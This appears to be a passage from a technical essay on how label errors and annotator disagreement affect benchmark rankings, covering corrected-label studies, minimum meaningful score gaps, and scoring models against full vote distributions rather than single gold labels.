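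Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on a second image collection, CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled images alone, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned patterns in the labelling errors. In the earlier formula, they had a higher *w* and a lower *t*, but the error rate was too low for this to outweigh their advantage on the other images. Northcutt and colleagues then raised the proportion of originally mislabelled images in the test, and an increase of 6% was enough for a small model, ResNet-18, to overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

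A more recent study, Guo's *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), found many more errors but only modest changes in rank. It used a new human relabelling of ImageNet to check ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model couldn't classify however it zoomed in. Of the images from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet scoring models against the corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2) and moved none of the ten leading models by more than two places. Presumably the leading models lost and gained points on much the same images.

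Corrections changed the results much more in a test of turning questions into database queries. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports new scores for 16 systems on a corrected subset of the BIRD benchmark. Twelve improved and four got worse, with relative changes from −7% to +31%. The systems moved five places in the ranking on average, and as many as nine in either direction. Some of this movement could come from systems whose scores were close to begin with. *SALUS* (2026), an audit of the same benchmark, concludes that even BIRD's hidden test set can't reliably rank the leading systems.

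None of these tests concerns implied meaning, and a careful checker can establish the answers for most photographs and database queries. When a remark is contested, new annotators may replace one defensible label with another. Jha's comparison of expert and crowd labels suggests that this can change rankings even though nobody has corrected a mistake.

### Finding the smallest gap worth reporting

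To work out how large a gap in scores has to be to be meaningful, a builder can start by estimating the error rate of the labels. This takes about 20 new votes, from the same pool of voters, on each item in a random sample of the benchmark. If the new votes overturn 16 of 200 labels, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. Items on which the new votes split almost evenly should be counted separately as contested, because neither reading is clearly an error.

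The sample must be random, because label errors are more common among the items that models get wrong. In Guo's data, 11% of all ImageNet labels were wrong, compared with 61% among images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

The next step is to look for a pattern in the errors. If 13 of the 16 overturned labels were more literal than their replacements, the annotators probably favoured literal readings, since 13 or more would be too literal only about 1% of the time if errors were equally likely in either direction. Errors can also share an origin. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in older benchmarks reappear in newer ones built from them, sometimes across many generated variants of one item. DRInQ has several scenes for the same question, so its builders could check whether the overturned labels come from only a few questions.

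Sixteen errors are too few to show which of two models benefits from a slant. The builder can settle this by collecting new votes on every item where the two models chose different options. If they differ on a quarter of DRInQ's 819 items, this takes about 4,100 votes on 205 items. Label errors on the other items affect both models equally and can stay. The builder should recheck the items each model won as well as those it lost, or the corrections will favour one model. New votes from the same pool of annotators won't expose a slant that most of them share, so detecting it requires annotators from elsewhere.

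The last step is to combine ordinary sampling error with an allowance for patterned label errors:

smallest gap = 1.96 × √(*d*/*N*) + allowance

Here *N* is the number of items, and *d* is the share on which one model matches the label and the other doesn't. Suppose *N* is 819, *d* is 20% and the labels' error rate is 8%. Sampling error alone then requires a gap of 3.1 points between the two models' scores. The additional allowance for label errors depends on what the builder knows about them.

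| What the builder knows | Allowance | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| The errors are random | 0 | 3.1 points |
| On mislabelled items, one model picks the wrong label 20 points more often and the true reading 20 points less often | 0.08 × 0.4 = 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| Nothing about the pattern | 2 × 0.08 = 16 points | 19 points |

The builder doesn't need to allow for random errors, because they shrink the gap between models' scores without reversing it. The difference between 3 and 19 points comes entirely from what the builder knows about the pattern of errors, so rechecking the items on which models differ can be more useful than adding new ones.

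These figures apply to two models the builder chose in advance. A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ by more than sampling error. The top model has probably also been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much this inflates the leaders' scores and groups together models that the data can't rank. On one leaderboard, 13 models shared the top group. On another, which tests customer-service agents for an airline, the leader's score fell by about 3 points after the correction, and five of the seven models shared the top group.

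A rule such as "up to 5% label errors is acceptable" would therefore be misleading. An error rate of 3% can't reverse a lead of 10 points, however the errors are distributed, but it can easily reverse a lead of 1 point if the errors favour one model. The ranking of models on ImageNet-Hard changed little, although nearly a third of the labels Guo checked were wrong. A builder who wants to report a model's accuracy, rather than its rank, has to worry about random errors as well.

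GPT-4o scored 82% on DRInQ's full set, only 1 point above GPT-5 Mini's score with fuller guidance. The builders could be sure that label errors hadn't reversed a true 1-point lead, whichever items they affected, only if at most four of the 819 labels were wrong. Even with perfect labels, they would need about 7,700 items to distinguish that lead from a tie, if one model was right and the other wrong on 20% of items.

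## Keeping the votes instead of a single label

When ten annotators split 6, 3 and 1 between three readings of an item, a gold label records only the most popular reading. A dataset builder can instead publish all ten votes and score models against them. This takes little extra work once the builder has collected the votes, and anyone who wants a single label can still work out the majority from them.

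### Three ways to score one item

Suppose six of ten annotators hear "Don't you feel cold?" as a request to close the window, three as an expression of concern, and one as a literal question. The vote distribution *h* is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

One way to score a model is to compare *h* with the model's own distribution *p*, which comes from the probabilities it gives to the options or from its answers over many runs. The Jensen-Shannon distance measures the gap. We average the two distributions to get *m* = (*h* + *p*)/2 and then calculate

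distance = √(½ Σ *h<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*h<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>*) + ½ Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub>(*p<sub>k</sub>*/*m<sub>k</sub>*))

where an option with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. For a model that puts everything on "request", *p* is (1, 0, 0) and *m* is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The two sums are 0.151 and 0.322, so the distance is √0.236 = 0.49.

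Another way is to list the acceptable readings and give full credit for any of them. If a reading needs at least 20% of the votes to be listed, the list contains the request and the expression of concern.

The builder can also have the model predict each annotator's vote, usually after showing it some of that annotator's earlier votes. The error is the share of predictions that are wrong. A model that predicts "request" for every annotator is wrong about four in ten of them.

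The table compares four models. Higher is better in the columns for the majority label and the accepted readings, and lower is better in the other two.

| What the model does | Majority label | Jensen-Shannon distance | Any accepted reading | Per-annotator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "request" | 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Always answers "concern" | 0 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Always answers "literal question" | 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.90 |
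| Knows the 6–3–1 split, but not who votes for what | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |

The model in the last row predicts the distribution of votes perfectly, but if it assigns its six, three and one predictions to people at random, it matches only 4.6 of them on average. It would match six by predicting "request" for everyone. A benchmark's builder therefore has to decide whether it should measure how divided readers are, whether an answer is defensible, or which readers hear which meaning.

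*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026) used the distribution approach on implicature items. The study measured how well several ways of getting a language model to interpret a remark predicted the mix of target, competitor and distractor answers that people gave. A procedure based on Grice's account predicted the mix far better than simply asking the language model. Accuracy counts only the target answers, so it can't show whether a model's other answers resemble people's.

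### From crowd truth to human label variation

The argument for keeping votes is older than today's language models. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) had crowd workers read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. The workers all agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but disagreed about one that said people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were scarce. A reader can infer from the second sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, because the shortage would otherwise be irrelevant, but the sentence doesn't state it.

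Aroyo and Welty took the disagreement as a sign that the sentence was unclear. They treated the vote counts as a vector and measured how closely it pointed towards each answer. On the window item, "request" would score 6/√(6² + 3² + 1²) = 0.88 and "concern" 0.44, whereas a unanimous answer scores 1. They weighted each sentence by its top score, so a model is penalised less for getting an unclear sentence wrong.

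They also objected to detailed guidelines that force agreement. One set told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed. Under that rule, the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" places Lewinsky in the capital.

Aroyo and Welty claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Keeping the votes doesn't require accepting that claim, and their own method doesn't fit it very well. They labelled as low quality any worker who consistently disagreed with the crowd and generally agreed with no other worker, which assumes that some votes are worse than others.

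*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between annotators' labels, excluding errors such as lapses of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. In one example, someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies, "I'm just mad at my agent." A reader could reasonably take that as yes or no.

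Plank contrasts methods that resolve variation in labels, by merging votes or dropping items with low agreement, with methods that learn from it. Majority labels and DRInQ's filter both resolve it. Plank also found that most papers proposing ways to learn from varied labels still tested their models against single labels, and that researchers had largely neglected the problem of separating errors from real variation.

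Other researchers have developed this into an approach called perspectivism, which tries to preserve the viewpoints of individuals and groups. After reviewing more than 110 works, Xu and Jurgens describe a shift from predicting one consensus label to predicting the labels of individual annotators, then of groups. Recently, a few methods have begun to predict the whole distribution of labels. Jury Learning, a 2022 method, predicts how particular people would vote and lets the user choose who sits on the jury. Xu and Jurgens warn that researchers often treat disagreement as a fixed property of a dataset, when some of it comes from confusion, fatigue or a badly designed task.

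Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) are more critical of current practice. In a review of research from 2020 to 2025, they call treating disagreement as noise a "consensus trap". This criticism applies more to builders who discard split votes without looking at them than to those who use agreement to find clear items and say that their scores cover only those items.

### Items with several valid labels

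Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 sentence pairs, each with a set of acceptable answers. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. About 35% of the pairs have more than one valid label, and each label comes with a rewrite that makes the corresponding reading explicit.

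One pair consists of "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car." The second sentence might still be true if the speaker is worried about a missing cat, but it is false if the speaker is breaking bad news. When nine crowd workers had to choose one label, seven chose "neither" and two chose "contradicts". Liu and colleagues then replaced "I'm afraid" with "I'm worried" or "I'm sorry to share that", and all nine agreed on the label for each version.

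Across the ambiguous items tested, agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) rose from 0.12 for the original sentences to 0.67 for the rewrites. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the wording rather than from lasting differences between the workers. But linguists had selected these items for their ambiguity, so the result doesn't show how much disagreement in other benchmarks has the same cause.

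Linguistics students proposed the labels for most items, two students per item, and one of the researchers settled the final set. Crowd workers then checked these expert labels on the ambiguous items. The workers accepted 96.7% of the intended readings as possible, but they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors. Some distractors were close paraphrases and may have been valid readings. Still, a builder who asks people what a remark could mean will probably get a list that is too inclusive.

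A set of labels also allows stricter scoring than giving credit for any accepted reading. Under exact matching, a model gets a point only if it names every valid label and no others. The best classifier that Liu and colleagues trained scored 43.6% on this measure, compared with 14.3% for guessing at random among the seven possible sets.

The results for language models are now of historical interest, because much newer models have replaced the ones tested. GPT-4 did best at writing out the different readings, but crowd workers judged only 32% of its attempts correct, compared with about 90% for the dataset's own. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it also gave contradictory answers, accepting that a sentence could mean either one, that it could only mean the first, and that it could only mean the second. Two years later, *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 ambiguous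 items from AmbiEnt, and they detected the ambiguity at most 21% of the time.

### The 2025 shared task on sarcasm and irony

The third Learning with Disagreements competition tested how well systems could predict people's votes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* reports that 15 teams submitted predictions. Task A was to predict the vote distribution for each item, and Task B was to predict each annotator's vote. Two of the four datasets were the irony collection MultiPICo, with yes-or-no votes, and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, with ratings from 1 to 6.

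The organisers dropped cross-entropy, a common measure they had used before, because even a perfect prediction gets a worse score when people disagree. The score for a perfect prediction is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1.30 when it splits 6–3–1. For irony distributions they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For sarcasm they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of scale points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. In Task B they used the error rate for irony and, for sarcasm, the average distance between the predicted rating and each person's actual rating, as a fraction of the scale.

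Opt-ICL came first overall and led on both datasets. The table compares it with random predictions and with a baseline that gave every item the most frequent distribution or label in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset and task | Random | Most frequent | Opt-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, distribution | 0.687 | 0.518 | 0.422 |
| Irony, individual votes | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
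| Sarcasm, distribution | 1.543 | 1.170 | 0.746 |
| Sarcasm, individual ratings | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 |

On a yes-or-no question, the Manhattan distance is twice the error in the predicted share. Opt-ICL's predictions of the share of people who would call a reply ironic were therefore off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. PromotionGo, which entered only this task, tied with Opt-ICL at a distance of 0.428. Opt-ICL's gain over the baseline was larger on sarcasm, at about a third in both tasks.

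Predicting individual irony votes was much harder. Opt-ICL got 28.9% of them wrong and the baseline 31.6%, and no other system did significantly better than the baseline. The organisers suspect that the task was hard because there were so many annotators (506). Judging by the window item, another reason may be that a system that can't tell who will dissent does best by predicting the majority answer for everyone, which is close to what the baseline does.

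*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes the winning system, a language model trained first on more than 40 datasets with a lot of disagreement and then on each competition dataset. To predict someone's vote, Sorensen and Choi gave the model as many of that person's earlier votes as would fit. These examples accounted for much of the system's success, while demographic information added almost nothing. The three leading teams all predicted individual votes and added them up to produce their distributions.

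On the other two datasets, which cover paraphrase and inference, systems beat the baseline by much more. But only four people labelled each dataset, and the best systems had access to the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict how a new annotator will interpret a remark.

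### Too few votes and careless votes

MultiPICo has about five votes per item, which is too few to measure a distribution well. If 60% of a population find a reply ironic, the share among five annotators will differ from that by about 17 percentage points on average. A model that predicted the true split would then get an average Manhattan distance of 0.33, not far below Opt-ICL's 0.422. For other splits between 50–50 and 90–10, the average ranges from 0.24 to 0.38. A system can beat this limit only by using information about the five individual annotators.

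With so few votes, the choice of measure can change which of two models scores better. Suppose 90% of people hear a request. A model that predicts 90% gets an average distance of 0.24 against five votes, while a model that predicts 100% gets 0.20, because five votes are unanimous 59% of the time. Adding up the squared differences instead puts the correct model ahead, with an average of 0.036 against 0.056, because chance variation in the votes then adds the same expected amount to every model's score.

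Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew smaller samples from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item to see how many votes are enough. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the votes are spread, correlated with its 100-vote value at only 0.44 for three votes, 0.74 for ten and 0.85 for twenty. When Kohli trained models on the samples, ten votes gave 91% of the improvement that 100 gave in matching people's distributions, but only 74% of the improvement in recognising which items divide people. These figures come from one kind of task, though Aroyo and Welty likewise found that distributions settled at about 15 workers per sentence.

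Fewer votes can be enough when the builder needs only an average over many items. Omar and colleagues found that their test of whether a model can replace an annotator gave stable results with three votes per item, as long as there were at least 100 items.

Careless votes are harder to deal with because they look like real differences in interpretation. If 15% of annotators click at random among five options, an item that every careful annotator reads the same way will get 88% of its votes for that reading and 3% for each of the others. If the careless annotators all click the same wrong option, the item will seem to have a second reading with 15% support.

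Filtering out spammers can make the data worse. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means (19 of 123 annotators in one, 40 of 207 in the other). The filters relied only on annotators' votes, and they worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators. When they removed more, the remaining votes drifted away from those of the genuine annotators.

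Most spammers voted much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Filters that look for erratic voters therefore often remove honest dissenters. CrowdTruth, which developed from Aroyo and Welty's work, reduced the variety of votes fastest of the three. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend checking how long people take and asking test questions with known answers.

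### A distribution still belongs to one pool

Keeping the votes doesn't make the annotators more representative. Suppose that 80% of people raised with indirect requests hear "Don't you feel cold?" as a request, but only 30% of people used to blunt requests do. If 60% of a pool comes from the first background and 40% from the second, 60% of its votes will be for "request". If the proportions are reversed, 50% will be. Neither figure matches the rate in either group, and a model that matches one pool's votes exactly will be wrong about the other pool.

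The votes are still more useful than a label here. If the builder recorded the annotators' backgrounds, someone else can separate the groups or reweight the votes to match another population. Xu and Jurgens caution that models given sparse data about a group may fall back on stereotypes. They also note that most evaluations report differences between groups without defining a fair result. A builder who keeps every vote still has to decide whose votes matter for the benchmark's purpose.

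### Acting on one reading, or asking

An assistant eventually has to act, and choosing a reading at random in proportion to the votes is a poor way to decide what to do. If guests who say "Don't you feel cold?" are making a request 60% of the time, an assistant that always treats the question as a request will be right more often than one that does so only 60% of the time.

The distribution is more useful for deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a wrong action causes 10 points of annoyance and a question causes 2. If there is a 40% chance that "request" is the wrong reading, acting on it causes 4 points on average (0.4 × 10), so it is better to ask. If 95% of guests meant a request, acting would cause only 0.5 points on average, so it would be better not to ask. A benchmark that scores only the top reading can't show whether a model distinguishes these two cases. However,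 the share of readers who hear a request is only a rough guide to how often speakers mean one, because a majority of readers can misunderstand a speaker.

Letting the model ask questions is a better test of this skill. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tests models this way on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and chart requests. Besides task success, it reports the share of conversations in which the model makes no incorrect assumption and asks no irrelevant or repeated question. A model therefore can't score well by always guessing or by asking about everything. None of these tasks involves implied meaning, but a builder could use the same design for indirect remarks, with a simulated speaker who knows the intended meaning.

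### When a single label is enough

A single label is better when nearly everyone agrees. As Kohli notes, the distribution is then almost the same as the label, and the extra votes are wasted money. A single label also suits items where the text makes the answer clear, such as the newspaper preprints that cost "as low as" 5 or 6 cents, because the dissenting votes there are mistakes that a model shouldn't learn. If a builder can afford only three to five votes per item, a majority label on clear items is easier to defend than a distribution estimated from so few.

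When annotators disagree, scoring a model against a single label can penalise it for predicting their split correctly. Kohli gives the example of 100 annotators who split 62, 25 and 13 across three answers. A model that gives the top answer a probability of 62% matches the annotators exactly, but the usual check of a model's confidence compares it with the majority label, so it counts as underconfident and looks worse than a model that is 99% sure.

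A single label can also support conclusions that the votes don't. Models did better on CEI's deflection scenes (21%), where the students agreed least, than on sarcasm, where they agreed most. Chun and colleagues concluded from this that models fail differently from people. But the students hardly agreed about deflection at all, so three other students might have given many of those scenes a different gold label. The individual votes would show how often the models' "wrong" answers on deflection matched a student's.
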